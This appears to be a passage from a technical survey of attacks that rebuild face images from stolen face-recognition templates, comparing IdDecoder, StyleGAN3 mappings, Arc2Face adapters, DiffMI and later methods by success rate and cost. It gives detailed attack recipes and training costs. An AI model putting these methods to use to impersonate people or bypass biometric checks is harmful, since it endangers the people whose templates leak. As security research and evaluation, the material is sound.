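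*IdDecoder* (Le and Carlsson, 2023) combines a trained decoder with a search. The decoder converts a template into StyleGAN's internal description of a face, which has separate parts for coarse features such as pose and face shape, medium ones such as hairstyle, and fine ones such as colouring. The search then refines this description in 20 to 40 steps, which takes seconds. On LFW, ArcFace accepted all the rebuilt faces at its usual distance threshold, though Le and Carlsson do not state the false match rate there. Dlib, an older recognition network, also accepted most of the faces rebuilt from ArcFace and FaceNet templates at its own threshold.

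Le and Carlsson call IdDecoder a black-box attack, but its search sends gradients back through a recognition network, which requires that network's parameters. The label fits only if a stand-in network supplies the gradients, and it is unclear whether one does. Le and Carlsson also write that the search minimizes the same loss used in training. That loss includes a comparison with the original photograph, and they do not explain what replaces the photograph when the attacker has only the template.

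With a different loss function, IdDecoder also produced faces that look like someone else but still match the template. Le and Carlsson used these faces to replace the other person in LFW's test pairs of different people, and all three recognition networks they tested then did little better than guessing. Kim and colleagues also generated faces that matched a template without resembling the person it came from.

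### From a template to StyleGAN3

Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel (2023), in *Face Reconstruction from Facial Templates by Learning Latent Space of a Generator Network*, trained a decoder that uses StyleGAN3, a later version of the generator, for nearly all of the drawing. In StyleGAN3, a mapping network first converts the random numbers *z* into an intermediate code *w*, also a list of numbers, and a synthesis network then draws the face that *w* describes. The possible codes *w* form a latent space. Image editing programs often work in this space because it is easier to control than the space of random inputs.

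Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel kept the synthesis network as it was and replaced the mapping network with a small one of their own, only two layers deep. It takes a template plus eight random numbers and outputs a code, which the synthesis network turns into a face. They trained it on 90% of FFHQ, a public collection of 70,000 portraits without names. For each training photograph *x* they computed the template *t* = F(*x*), rebuilt an image G(*t*), and measured two errors:

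L_pixel = average of ‖x − G(t)‖²

L_ID = average of ‖F_loss(x) − F_loss(G(t))‖²

The pixel loss compares the two images point by point. The identity loss compares their embeddings from F_loss, a recognition network whose parameters the attacker knows. Training minimizes the sum of the two losses. If the attacker has white-box access to the network that made the stolen template, F_loss can be that network. Otherwise, the attacker uses a different network whose parameters he knows. Duong and colleagues had to build a copy of the black-box network to get gradients, but this method can get them from any good recognition network available to the attacker in full.

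A third component keeps the output looking like a face. The synthesis network draws faces only from codes that resemble those it met in its own training, and most lists of numbers don't. Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel therefore trained another network, the critic, to tell StyleGAN3's own codes from those of their mapping network. If C(*w*) is the critic's score for a genuine code and C(*ŵ*) its score for a code computed from a template, the critic learns to minimize

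average of C(w) − average of C(ŵ)

so that genuine codes score low and computed ones high. At the same time the mapping network learns to minimize the average of C(*ŵ*), and so to produce codes that the critic can't distinguish from genuine ones.

They retrained the system without some of its components to see which ones mattered, and attacked ArcFace with full knowledge of its parameters. The second test set, MOBIO, contains pictures of 150 people taken with mobile devices. The FMR is again 0.1%.

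| Training | Success on MOBIO | Success on LFW |
|---|---|---|
| Critic, pixel and identity loss | 92.38% | 86.82% |
| Critic, identity loss only | 82.38% | 80.74% |
| Critic, pixel loss only | 0% | 0.07% |
| No critic, pixel and identity loss | 0% | 0.02% |
| No critic, identity loss only | 0% | 0.02% |

A success rate of 0.07% is below the false match rate, so the attack works no better than presenting a stranger's photograph. Without the critic, training did not converge. With the critic but no identity loss, the method probably produces plausible faces of the wrong people, because hair, clothing and background take up many more pixels than the small differences that identify someone.

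This design needs the identity loss, but inversion can work without it. NbNet with the pixel loss alone reached 89.52% in Mai and colleagues' easier test. The other design choices mattered less. Without the eight random numbers, the success rate on MOBIO fell from 92.38% to 74.76%. When the mapping network produced StyleGAN3's random input *z* instead of the code *w*, the rate fell to 41.42%.

### Five attack settings

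Such an attack can involve three recognition networks: the one that made the template, the one that supplies the identity loss, and the one in the system the thief wants to enter. Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel defined five settings according to which of these networks are the same. They took templates from ArcFace and ElasticFace and attacked systems based on those two and three other networks. The ranges cover all the combinations they tried at an FMR of 0.1%.

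| Setting | Access to the network that made the template | Source of the identity loss | System under attack | MOBIO | LFW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | White-box | That same network | The one that leaked the template | 88–92% | 83–87% |
| 2 | White-box | That same network | A different one | 64–82% | 36–78% |
| 3 | Black-box | The attacker's own network | The one that leaked the template | 82–89% | 77–83% |
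| 4 | Black-box | The network of the system under attack | A different one | 74–87% | 68–83% |
| 5 | Black-box | The attacker's own network | A different one | 54–75% | 28–67% |

The highest rate, 92.38%, comes from attacking ArcFace on MOBIO with full knowledge of ArcFace. The lowest, 28.45%, comes from LFW. There the thief had an ArcFace template, trained with ElasticFace, and attacked a system that used HRNet, which he knew nothing about. The lowest rate is still nearly 300 times the rate at which the system accepts random strangers.

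Keeping the network's parameters secret protected ArcFace somewhat, lowering the attack's success rate from 92.38% to 81.90% on MOBIO and from 86.82% to 77.16% on LFW. It did not protect ElasticFace, where the black-box attacker, who used ArcFace for the identity loss, succeeded slightly more often than the attacker who trained with ElasticFace's own parameters. ArcFace was also the better source of the identity loss for templates from HRNet. An attacker with a strong public recognition network may therefore not need to know the internals of the network he attacks.

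Even a black-box attacker needs extensive access, because training the mapping network requires a template for each of about 63,000 photographs. The attacker could generate these with a copy of the vendor's software, but not with an online service that returns only "match" or "no match" and never the embeddings. Training took about two days on one gaming graphics card.

Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel ran earlier black-box methods through the same tests. With ArcFace templates and the ArcFace system on LFW, the better of two NbNet versions succeeded 40% of the time, Vendrow and Vendrow's search 59%, and a 2023 search based on a genetic algorithm 75%, compared with 77% for their new trained mapping. When the same images were given to the ElasticFace system, the genetic search dropped to 50%, but the mapping dropped only to 68%. A search that repeatedly adjusts an image to suit one network may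 exploit that network's quirks, an effect Wang and colleagues observed. NbNet reached 95% in its own paper; its success rate was lower here because the recognition network and training pictures were different.

The method doesn't depend on a particular template format. VGGFace, an older network, crops and aligns images differently and produces templates of 2,048 numbers. Faces rebuilt from these templates passed the ArcFace system on LFW 87% of the time.

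### Why accurate systems accept more rebuilt faces

One might expect a better recognition network to be harder to fool. Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel found that the more accurate networks generally accepted more faces rebuilt from another system's templates. For faces rebuilt from ArcFace templates on LFW, with white-box access to ArcFace, the figures were:

| System under attack | Accepts real photos of the person | Accepts rebuilt faces |
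|---|---|---|
| ElasticFace | 94.70% | 74.20% |
| Swin | 87.83% | 58.86% |
| HRNet | 78.43% | 36.57% |
| AttentionNet | 72.77% | 36.40% |

A likely reason is that a rebuilt face works like another imperfect picture of the enrolled person. An accurate network tolerates poor light, odd angles and changes of hairstyle, and this tolerance extends to the flaws of a rebuilt face. AttentionNet rejects more than a quarter of the real photographs at this threshold, so it also rejects many rebuilt faces.

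Accuracy can't be the whole explanation. ElasticFace accepted 78 rebuilt faces for every 100 real photographs it accepted, and HRNet only 47. On MOBIO, all the networks accepted more than 97% of real photographs, yet their acceptance of rebuilt faces ranged from 70% to 82%. ElasticFace may be especially vulnerable to faces rebuilt from ArcFace templates because the two networks are similar. All five networks learned from the same collection of celebrity photographs, but these two also have similar training objectives. No experiment in the paper separates the effect of this similarity from that of accuracy.

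An operator can't benefit from the weaker networks' resistance to rebuilt faces. If Anna's door used AttentionNet, it would reject more rebuilt faces, but on photographs like those in LFW it would also reject Anna about one time in four.

### Which parts of the face matter

Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel next asked which parts of a rebuilt face make its embedding resemble the original's. They used Grad-CAM, which maps the image regions that most influence a network's output. In their examples, the eyes, nose and lips mattered most, and the area around the eyes usually came first. Overall face shape, hair and skin texture often mattered little. They conclude that templates do not encode these attributes well.

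The maps support only the conclusion that these regions contribute little to a match. A template can still contain information that hardly affects the match. Terhörst and colleagues could predict grey hair and beards, so templates contain at least some information about hair, though it may be too coarse to rebuild a particular hairstyle. The faces that Le and Carlsson rebuilt fit this reading, since most looked straight ahead with a neutral expression, and their sex and skin colour usually matched the original.

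The rebuilt faces did not preserve those traits for everyone. In Le and Carlsson's examples, three of four faces rebuilt from photographs of African people appeared white, as did one of four from photographs of Asian people. Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel's failures also included elderly people and people with dark skin. They attribute this to imbalances in the photographs used to train the recognition network, StyleGAN3 and the mapping network. These failures do not reliably protect such people, since an attacker could train on a more balanced collection. A rebuilt face that fails to match may still mislead anyone who takes it for a portrait. Researchers need separate tests to determine how closely human observers think rebuilt faces resemble the real people, and whether the faces work in front of a camera.

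### Rebuilding a face from part of a template

An operator might split each template across several servers, so that a thief who breaks into one gets only some of the numbers. *Face Reconstruction from Partially Leaked Facial Embeddings* (Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel, 2024) tests how much of a template an attacker needs to reconstruct a face. It assumes that the attacker knows which positions the stolen numbers come from and has white-box access to the recognition network.

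Here they used a plain decoder instead of StyleGAN3. They adapted it from Otroshi Shahreza, Krivokuća Hahn and Marcel (2022), *Face Reconstruction from Deep Facial Embeddings using a Convolutional Neural Network*, and it produces small images of 112 by 112 pixels. They deleted random positions from the training templates and trained the decoder to rebuild the whole face from the rest. The identity loss compared the complete templates of the rebuilt and original faces, so the decoder learned to produce a face whose template would also match in the deleted positions.

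These success rates are for ArcFace at an FMR of 0.1%. AgeDB, which contains photographs of famous people at widely different ages, is the hardest of the three tests.

| Share of the template stolen | MOBIO | LFW | AgeDB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (about 51 numbers) | 40.0% | 51.6% | 12.3% |
| 20% (about 102 numbers) | 91.8% | 87.3% | 47.8% |
| 50% (256 numbers) | 99.9% | 96.1% | 80.9% |
| 90% (about 461 numbers) | 100% | 96.6% | 84.8% |
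| Real photograph of the person | 99.98% | 96.4% | 98.1% |

If five servers each hold a fifth of Anna's template, a thief who breaks into any one of them has roughly a nine-in-ten chance of getting past the system, based on tests on MOBIO and LFW. A complete FaceNet template identifies people well with only 128 numbers, so the 102 numbers in a fifth of a longer template can plausibly hold most of what distinguishes a face. The success rate drops quickly below a fifth, but a tenth of the template still got the attacker past the system about half the time on LFW.

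On MOBIO and LFW, the ArcFace system accepted faces rebuilt from at least half of the template about as often as real photographs. On AgeDB it accepted them much less often than real photographs, so the rebuilt faces lacked some of the information ArcFace uses to recognize a person across decades.

On LFW, the plain decoder also did better with half of a template (96%) than the StyleGAN3 method did with a whole one (87%). The two studies differ in their training details, but one possible reason is that StyleGAN3 can generate only the kinds of faces it has learned, which may not include the closest match to a template. A plain decoder can set any pixel to any colour. Its small, less polished picture is therefore good enough for a thief who injects the image behind the camera, and may even work better.

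## What did large pretrained face generators change?

Until 2024, a thief had to train a decoder or run a slow search for each recognition network he attacked. Large image generators have since removed most of that work. Developers train them to draw a given person from a face embedding, so that users can put someone into new scenes or styles. The thief only has to convert a stolen template into the kind of embedding the generator takes as input.

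### Generators that take an embedding as input

*Arc2Face* (Paraperas Papantoniou, Lattas and colleagues, 2024) presented such a generator, built on Stable Diffusion, a public model that makes pictures from text. A diffusion model starts from random noise and, guided by a written prompt, removes a little at each step until a picture remains. Arc2Face uses the same wording in every prompt and puts an ArcFace embedding where the person's name would go. Its developers retrained the model on 42 million face photographs and their embeddings, so the embedding alone determines who appears, while the starting noise determines the rest, such as pose and expression.

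IP-Adapter-FaceID, a similar public tool, adds layers to a text-to-image model through which a face embedding influences the picture alongside an ordinary text prompt.

Each of these generators works with the embeddings of only one recognition network. Arc2Face needs embeddings from an ArcFace network trained on the WebFace42M dataset. An ArcFace network trained on other photographs arranges its embeddings differently, so Arc2Face would generate the wrong people's faces from its templates. Retraining the generator for every stolen database would take tens of millions of photographs.

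### Translating the template

The thief has already met this problem when linking two databases, and the same solution works here. He collects public photographs of faces and runs each one through two networks. Let *aᵢ* be the template that the victim's network computes from photograph *i*, and *bᵢ* the embedding that the generator's own network computes from it. He then looks for the function M that minimizes the mean squared error

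L(M) = average of ‖M(aᵢ) − bᵢ‖²

and gives the generator M(*t*) instead of the stolen template *t*. This takes only black-box access to the victim's network, and the photographs need no names. The generator plays no part in the training, which makes the training cheap.

In the earlier three-number example, one network turned Anna's photograph into (0.48, 0.60, 0.64) and another turned it into (0.60, −0.64, −0.48). If a generator takes the second kind as input, M has to output the second number, then the third with its sign reversed, then the first with its sign reversed. This matrix has nine entries and each photograph supplies three equations, so three sufficiently different faces determine all nine. For templates of 512 numbers, the matrix has 262,144 entries and each photograph supplies 512 equations, so about 512 photographs are enough. Real networks don't follow such a rule exactly,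 and extra photographs help to average out the deviations.

*Exploring the Interchangeability of CNN Embedding Spaces* (2020) estimated linear maps between the embeddings of four common face recognition networks and tested them on LFW. McNeely-White and colleagues concluded from their larger comparison that the embeddings of different networks are linear transformations of one shared space. This is to be expected for networks that learned from the same labels, because each network multiplies its embedding by a final matrix to get a score for every label. If the scores agree, the two matrices together give the translation between embeddings. Face recognition networks trained on different people share no labels, so this argument does not apply to them, and the evidence for a shared space is empirical.

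### The adapter of 2024

Otroshi Shahreza, George and Marcel (2024) were the first to attack recognition systems this way, in *Face Reconstruction from Face Embeddings using Adapter to a Face Foundation Model*. Their M, an adapter, is a single 512-by-512 linear layer. They trained it on 60,000 faces from FFHQ and passed its output to Arc2Face. The table shows how often different systems accepted faces rebuilt from ArcFace templates on LFW, at an FMR of 0.1%. The StyleGAN3 mapping is the black-box version of Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel's 2023 attack.

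| System under attack | Real photos of the person | StyleGAN3 mapping | Adapter and Arc2Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace (source of the template) | 96.4% | 77.1% | 95.7% |
| ElasticFace | 94.7% | 68.1% | 92.4% |
| HRNet | 78.4% | 28.5% | 76.2% |
| AttentionNet | 72.8% | 28.9% | 73.4% |
| RepVGG | 58.1% | 16.9% | 52.5% |

The largest change is in transfer. For every 100 real photographs it accepted, HRNet accepted 36 faces from the StyleGAN3 mapping and 97 from the adapter. The adapter mostly overcomes the resistance that weaker networks showed to the older attack. But the comparison with real photographs probably makes the rebuilt faces look slightly more successful than they are, because a rebuilt face seems to have been matched against the picture its template came from, while a real photograph has to match a different picture of the person.

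On AgeDB, a collection with large age differences, the ArcFace system accepted 86% of the adapter's faces, 49% of those from the StyleGAN3 mapping and 98% of real photographs. In the failures that Otroshi Shahreza and colleagues show, the rebuilt face often looks the wrong age and sometimes the wrong ethnicity. Extreme poses and expressions also cause errors, and some pictures have visible defects. A likely cause is that the adapter sometimes outputs an embedding unlike any that Arc2Face was trained on.

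The adapter needs little training data. Once the embeddings were available, training on 10,000 photographs took six seconds on a gaming graphics card and gave nearly the full success rate. Training the StyleGAN3 mapping had taken about two days. Otroshi Shahreza and colleagues write that 600 photographs are enough to outperform earlier methods, but their figures support this for only three of the six networks they attacked. For ArcFace, the adapter reaches 90.8% on LFW and the best earlier decoder reaches 90.7%. For ElasticFace, the corresponding figures are 82.9% and 92.3%. With 1,000 photographs, the adapter outperforms earlier methods on five of the six networks.

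This makes monitoring customers' submissions a weaker defence than it was against the StyleGAN3 mapping, which needed templates for about 63,000 photographs. A vendor whose online service returns embeddings might notice a customer submitting that many faces, but a thousand would look like ordinary use.

### Face embedding mapping

In *Realistic Face Reconstruction from Facial Embeddings via Diffusion Models*, Han, Li and Denzler (2026) applied the same idea to recognition models whose designers had tried to protect privacy. They translated templates for IP-Adapter-FaceID and always used the prompt "front portrait of a person". Their M is a three-layer network, which can also learn non-linear rules. They built one version as an ordinary network and another as a Kolmogorov–Arnold network (KAN), which learns a separate curve for each connection instead of applying the same fixed function everywhere.

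They trained both versions on 90% of FFHQ and tested them on 1,000 pictures from CelebA-HQ, a set of high-quality celebrity portraits, of people who were not in the training data. For each template they generated five portraits and submitted them to four other recognition networks at an FMR of 1%. The table gives the average success across those four networks. MAP2V, a 2024 method, searches among StyleGAN's faces without any training.

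| Network that made the template | Hides the input image | No translation | MAP2V | KAN mapping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRSE50 | no | 7.5% | 77.9% | 83.7% |
| IR152 | no | 6.2% | 73.8% | 77.2% |
| DCTDP | yes | 5.6% | 78.3% | 84.4% |
| HFCF | yes | 7.1% | 28.0% | 83.1% |
| PartialFace | yes | 5.5% | 77.2% | 83.9% |
| MinusFace | yes | 5.3% | 20.2% | 67.6% |

Han, Li and Denzler had designed HFCF themselves. The mapping succeeded about three times as often as MAP2V against HFCF and MinusFace. Most of the benefit came from the mapping itself rather than the KAN, which beat the ordinary network by only 0.5 to 5.8 percentage points.

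These are transfer rates, which makes them more impressive, but the threshold is lenient. An FMR of 1% accepts ten times as many strangers as the 0.1% used in most earlier tests. The column without translation suggests that the real FMR was even higher, because an untranslated template should produce an unrelated face, but 5% to 8% of these portraits passed. The averages also combine very different results from the judging networks. For IRSE50 templates, MobileFace accepted 99% of the portraits and GhostFaceNet 66%.

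The KAN mapping lost its advantage over MAP2V on poorer pictures, succeeding 63% of the time on 500 small images from LFW, compared with 65% for MAP2V. Make-up caused less difficulty. The mapping succeeded 85% of the time on a set of faces with make-up, compared with 92% for faces without it.

Han and colleagues also compared computing time and memory. One pass over the training photographs took 3 hours and used 4.3 GB of graphics memory, while a StyleGAN3 mapping took 51 hours and used 25 GB. Each portrait then took 2.6 seconds, compared with 111 seconds for MAP2V.

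#### Partial and protected templates

Han and colleagues also tested a thief who has only part of the template. They kept the mapping they had trained on complete templates and replaced the missing numbers with zeros. When less than 30% of the numbers were available, ArcFace still accepted 32.5% of the portraits. Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel's decoder, which they had trained on incomplete templates, had done much better with a fifth of a template, even at a stricter threshold. The lower figure here therefore probably reflects the lack of such training more than the protection that splitting a template offers.

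The last test used HFCF templates scrambled by one of three published transforms. This time, Han and colleagues trained the mapping on scrambled templates.

| Transform | MobileFace | ElasticFace | GhostFaceNet | ArcFace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.3% | 90.7% | 66.5% | 76.9% |
| MLP-Hash | 82.1% | 54.7% | 56.5% | 71.6% |
| SlerpFace | 79.4% | 9.3% | 7.8% | 15.4% |
| PolyProtect | 50.3% | 7.1% | 5.6% | 15.4% |

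The high rates against MLP-Hash were measured on a weakened version. The method is meant to give each person a different secret, but the experiment used one secret for everybody, so the mapping could learn it. PolyProtect was tested with separate secrets, and three of the four networks accepted the resulting faces only slightly more often than faces made from untranslated templates. MobileFace was the exception under both PolyProtect and SlerpFace. A face that passes one permissive network and fails three others is weak evidence that the thief recovered the person's face.

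### Why hiding the image leaves the template exposed

DCTDP, HFCF, PartialFace and MinusFace protect the photograph on its way to the recognition network. A customer's phone might alter a photograph before sending it to a bank, so that the bank can check the customer's identity without seeing the face. According to *FaceLinkGen* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2026), most of these designs assume that people recognize a face mainly from its low frequencies, the broad areas of light and dark, while machines can manage with the high frequencies, such as edges and fine texture. PartialFace removes the low frequencies and shuffles what is left. MinusFace trains a network to redraw the photograph, subtracts the redrawn version from the original, and shuffles the faint remainder.

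The system must still be able to tell people apart by their templates. If P is the step that hides the picture and F is the recognition network, the system stores F(P(*x*)). The thief trains a model to map F(P(*xᵢ*)) to *bᵢ*, treating P and F as one black box, so he never has to undo P. The generator supplies the low frequencies from what it has learned from millions of faces. Hiding the image can keep the photograph from an onlooker, but the thief faces much the same task as with an ordinary system.

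Guo and colleagues attacked one step earlier, on the altered picture itself. Their attacker is the bank, which follows the rules but wants to see its customers. They took a trained ArcFace network A and retrained a copy H to produce, from an altered picture, the embedding that A computes from the original:

L = 1 − cos(H(P(x)), A(x))

Arc2Face then generated a face from the result. The training data covered 30,000 people and the test data covered 2,000 others. Two commercial services were used to check the rebuilt faces. At a false match rate (FMR) of 0.001%, Face++ accepted 98.0% of the faces rebuilt from MinusFace pictures and 99.4% of those rebuilt from PartialFace pictures. Amazon's service accepted more than 99% of both.

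In the original tests of MinusFace and PartialFace, neural networks failed to restore the pictures. Guo and colleagues repeated the test and also failed, as Face++ accepted less than 1% of the restored faces. They then changed the training algorithm and added a standard normalization step, and the acceptance rate rose to 99.8% for MinusFace and 100% for PartialFace. The original tests had therefore only shown that the methods resist a badly trained network.

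A newer approach, *DecoyFace* (2026), is designed to make unauthorized reconstructions show a believable face of the wrong person, because a blurred result would reveal that the system is hiding something. This worked against a network that restores pixels, where Face++ accepted only 1.4% of the results as the real person. But the first requirement in *DecoyFace* is that the authorized recognition system must still be able to use the protected data to distinguish the true identity. Guo and colleagues trained H to extract that information, and Face++ accepted 81.0% of the resulting faces. They rebuilt DecoyFace from its description because its code is not public, though their version closely matched the published measurements.

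All three methods work without a secret key held by the user, so anyone who can run the protection on public photographs can make training pairs. The results don't cover systems in which such a key changes the output from person to person.

### DiffMI

Wang and colleagues' DiffMI uses a plain diffusion model of faces, which accepts only noise as input. The noise is 256 × 256 × 3 = 196,608 random numbers. Changing them changes the face, so the attacker searches for noise that produces a face matching the template. This method needs no translation and no training for each network.

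A simple search of this kind goes wrong because small disturbances in the noise grow into halos and patchy skin while the match score on the attacked network keeps improving. Wang and colleagues tried it on ArcFace templates from LFW and compared the results with other photographs of the same person. ArcFace accepted over 99% of the results, but FaceNet accepted only 72%, even when the search started from the best of 1,000 faces.

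DiffMI starts from better noise and changes it less. Wang and colleagues first collected 1,000 noise samples that passed a strict statistical test of randomness and produced a detectable face. Only 0.06% of the samples they drew qualified. Collecting them took 2.7 hours, but every later attack can reuse them. For each stolen template, they pick the three samples whose faces match it best and adjust these one after another, up to 100 times each, until one reaches a similarity of 0.98 or 0.99. For most networks, they also limit the total change to a length of 35. The noise typically has a length of √196,608, or about 443, so the search can alter it by roughly 8%. FaceNet accepted 91% of the faces that DiffMI rebuilt from ArcFace templates.

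Rebuilding each face takes between 98 and 256 seconds on a data-centre graphics card. The table shows the success rates on LFW when four networks compared the rebuilt faces with other photographs of the same people. Wang and colleagues average over all four networks, including the one they attacked. The last column excludes the attacked network.

| Network that made the template | Average, all four networks | Average, other three |
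|---|---|---|
| FaceNet | 74.5% | 66.5% |
| ArcFace | 94.7% | 93.1% |
| DCTDP | 92.9% | 90.7% |
| PartialFace | 84.4% | 79.6% |

FaceNet is the oldest network and has no special protection, yet other networks accepted fewer of the faces rebuilt from its templates than of those rebuilt from the two networks designed to resist inversion. The three networks besides FaceNet belong to one family of designs, which may help faces transfer among them. FaceNet is still not safe, since it accepted 98.6% of the faces rebuilt from its own templates.

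Ethnicity and age made little difference to the success rate. For ArcFace templates, it was 93.6% in a subset of 20 people from racial minorities, 96.6% in a subset of 20 older people, and 94.7% overall. The samples are small, but the failures seen with earlier generators can evidently be avoided.

These results assume white-box access. With black-box access, the attacker has to try changes and watch the similarity score. For PartialFace templates, 40% of the identities became recognizable after 20,000 queries each, and the gains slowed only beyond 100,000. The adapter needs about a thousand queries in total, however many faces the attacker rebuilds. DiffMI is therefore most useful to someone who has the victim's network and only a few templates. Even then, a plain decoder, an older kind of attack, can match it. One reached 95.0% on the same test with ArcFace templates, although it took a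 day and a half to train on two data-centre graphics cards and produces small, blurry images.

### Adding facial detail

A face reconstructed from a template can pass a recognition system even when individual features, such as the nose, are wrong. Two methods from Jinan University in China try to recover these features more accurately.

In *CLIP-FTI*, Dai, Shen and colleagues (2025) wrote lists of phrases describing different kinds of eyes, noses, mouths and other facial parts. For each training photograph, CLIP selects the phrase that fits each part best, and the embeddings of these phrases together describe the face. A small network learns to predict this description from the face's template, so after training the attacker needs only the template. A second network weighs the predicted description against the template and converts both into a code for StyleGAN3.

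Dai and colleagues call this the first inversion method to use information beyond the template, but during an attack the description comes from the template, so it can't contain anything about Anna that the template lacks. The phrases guide training, which helps the system use details already in the template.

When the templates came from ArcFace and the identity loss from ElasticFace, the method raised the success rate on LFW from 46.6% to 81.7% in the harder test, against other photographs of the same person at a false match rate of 0.1%. When the two networks were swapped, the rate rose only from 58.6% to 59.6%. The larger gain is uncertain because another table in the same paper lists 72.3% for the full method on what looks like the same test.

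In *LBFTI*, Shen, Gan and colleagues (2026) returned to training a decoder from scratch. Separate small generators draw the eyebrows, eyes, nose, mouth and skin from the template. A larger generator then combines these layers, receives the template a second time, and adds hair and background to produce a 128 by 128 pixel image. Finally, the researchers trained all the parts together. Without the second use of the template, the success rate in the harder test on LFW fell from 95.1% to 14.4%, so the separate features alone do not preserve identity well.

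At a false match rate of 0.1%, ArcFace accepted 95.1% of the faces rebuilt from its templates when they were compared with other photographs. ElasticFace accepted 94.1%, and FaceNet accepted 59.5%. The acceptance rate for ArcFace dropped to 33.0% on AgeDB, and the rate for faces rebuilt from ElasticFace templates dropped to 74.3% on LFW.

Shen and colleagues describe the attack as black-box, but their training penalizes the difference between the stolen template and the template of the rebuilt face. Minimizing that penalty in the usual way requires gradients through the recognition network. They list the same network as the source of both the templates and the loss, so their results seem to apply to a white-box attacker. The evidence for the individual layers is also uneven. Removing the skin generator lowered the success rate from 95.1% to 88.3% for ArcFace but from 74.3% to 0.01% for ElasticFace.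 The ElasticFace drop looks more like a failed training run than a measure of how much skin matters.

### Which results can be compared

It is tempting to rank these attacks by their headline percentages, but the studies measured different things.

| Study | Threshold | Test faces | Judging networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Otroshi Shahreza and colleagues | FMR 0.1% | MOBIO, LFW, AgeDB | The one attacked, and others |
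| Han and colleagues | FMR 1% | Mainly CelebA-HQ | Four others |
| Guo and colleagues | FMR 0.001% on Face++ | MS1M | Face++ and Amazon |
| Wang and colleagues | Equal error rate | LFW, CelebA-HQ | The one attacked and three others, averaged |
| Dai and colleagues | FMR 0.1% and 1% | LFW, CelebA-HQ, AgeDB | The one attacked, and others |
| Shen and colleagues | FMR 0.1% and 1% | LFW, AgeDB | The one attacked, and others |

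The equal error rate is the setting at which a system wrongly accepts strangers as often as it wrongly rejects the right person, so the FMR at that setting differs from network to network. Results also depend on the test faces. In Wang and colleagues' experiments with FaceNet, randomly generated faces unrelated to the template passed 4.5% of the time on CelebA-HQ and 0.9% on LFW.

Han and colleagues' 83.9% for PartialFace and Wang and colleagues' 84.4% do not show that the two attacks are equally good. Guo and colleagues' 99.4% for PartialFace is not comparable with either figure, because their attacker works from a whole altered picture instead of a template.

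Results for the same attack can differ between studies, even with the same dataset and nominal false match rate (FMR). Three of the studies ran Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel's StyleGAN3 mapping on ArcFace templates from LFW and compared the generated faces with the enrolled photographs at an FMR of 0.1%. The success rate was 77.1% in the adapter study, 95.0% in Dai and colleagues' study and 99.8% in Shen and colleagues' study. Using ArcFace for the identity loss as well probably raised the last figure. Differences in the choice of test pairs and in how the threshold was set may explain much of the gap between the first two.

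The ranking of methods can also change between studies. Dai and colleagues found that CLIP-FTI did far better than the StyleGAN3 mapping in the harder test on ArcFace templates. When Shen and colleagues ran both, CLIP-FTI reached 62.8% and the StyleGAN3 mapping 69.8%. Comparisons within one study are safer because every method is tested on the same photographs with the same threshold, but the researchers also choose how carefully to train the competing methods.

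## Do rebuilt faces look like the person and work at a real camera?

A high attack success rate doesn't show whether Anna's colleagues would recognize her in the rebuilt image, or whether a printout of it would open the office door. A thief who wants to log in to her account only needs an image that the software accepts. If he wants to find out whose template he has by looking at the face, or to get past a guard who checks the picture, the image must also look like her.

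### How acceptance and likeness come apart

Software can accept a picture as Anna even if nobody would take it for her. *Black-Box Face Recovery from Identity Features* (2020) calls the extreme case an "adversarial face", which has a high similarity score but looks like another person, or hardly like a face at all.

A rebuilt face can also be imperfect and still pass the matching threshold. *Template Inversion Attack using Synthetic Face Images against Real Face Recognition Systems* (Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel, 2024) used an ArcFace threshold of 0.24 on the LFW photo collection, set for a false match rate of 0.1%. On another collection, CFP, Rubab and colleagues measured an average ArcFace similarity of 0.49 between two real photographs of the same person and 0.08 between photographs of strangers. The collections differ, but a rebuilt face can evidently pass with about half the similarity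 that a real photograph typically has.

A picture can also resemble Anna but fail to match her in face recognition software, as a photograph of her sister might, because many people share the features it gets right. Rubab and colleagues translated templates for generators that normally take general image embeddings, then compared the resulting faces with the originals. The pairs agreed on 76% to 83% of the attributes tested, while unrelated faces agree on 58% to 63%. But the rebuilt faces matched the originals less well than Arc2Face's did, and Arc2Face's match scores averaged only 0.24 under ArcFace and 0.28 under AdaFace.

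### Why a second network is a better judge

The attacked network's score is a poor measure of a rebuilt face's quality because the attacker has fitted the image to that network. In the 2020 experiments on black-box recovery, rebuilt faces always scored above 0.9 on the attacked network, so the score could not be used to separate good results from bad ones. If a second network also accepts the image, the image probably contains something of the person, because it was not fitted to the second network's quirks.

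In *Assessing Privacy Risks from Feature Vector Reconstruction Attacks*, Wenger, Falzon and colleagues (2022) rebuilt faces with four methods and searched for each face in a collection of known people. The best method built up a picture from soft blobs. With the researchers' own networks, the right person appeared among the top matches at least 80% of the time. When they then enrolled 5,000 people with Microsoft's and Amazon's services, the rate fell below 5%, and many searches returned only wrong people. On Amazon's service, 77% of the best method's false matches went to the same wrong person, which suggests that the method leaves a similar trace on every face it makes.

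Later attacks, such as Guo and colleagues', do much better on commercial services. In *Breaking High Confidence*, Kim, Paik and colleagues (2026) succeeded 92.8% of the time on LFW against Amazon's service at its strict law-enforcement setting, a confidence score of 99. Their attacker has no stolen template and estimates one from 100 similarity scores returned by the service. The result shows that a strict threshold does not stop a good digital forgery, but Amazon's service is not an independent judge here because it is also the system being attacked.

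Changing the recognition network used to test the rebuilt faces can also change how methods compare. When Shen and colleagues switched from ArcFace to ElasticFace in their harder test on LFW, at an FMR of 0.1%, the success rate of the StyleGAN3 mapping fell from 69.8% to 35.4%, while the rate for their own layered decoder barely changed. However, ElasticFace resembles ArcFace, and the decoder did less well with AdaFace, which accepted 74.8% of its faces, and with FaceNet. Even if every network accepted a rebuilt face, a person might not see a likeness, since the networks could all rely on cues that people ignore.

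### Measuring likeness

Križaj, Plesh and colleagues argue in *Deep Face Decoder* that attack methods don't have to produce a good likeness, only a face whose template is close to the stolen one. They built their decoder in 2024 to let researchers see what a template contains, so they trained it to match the original photograph. The training penalizes differences between the rebuilt face and the photograph in colour, in edges and in the inner layers of a recognition network, and it counts errors in the central part of the face twice. They left out a critic network that rewards realistic pictures, because it can lead a decoder to invent convincing details.

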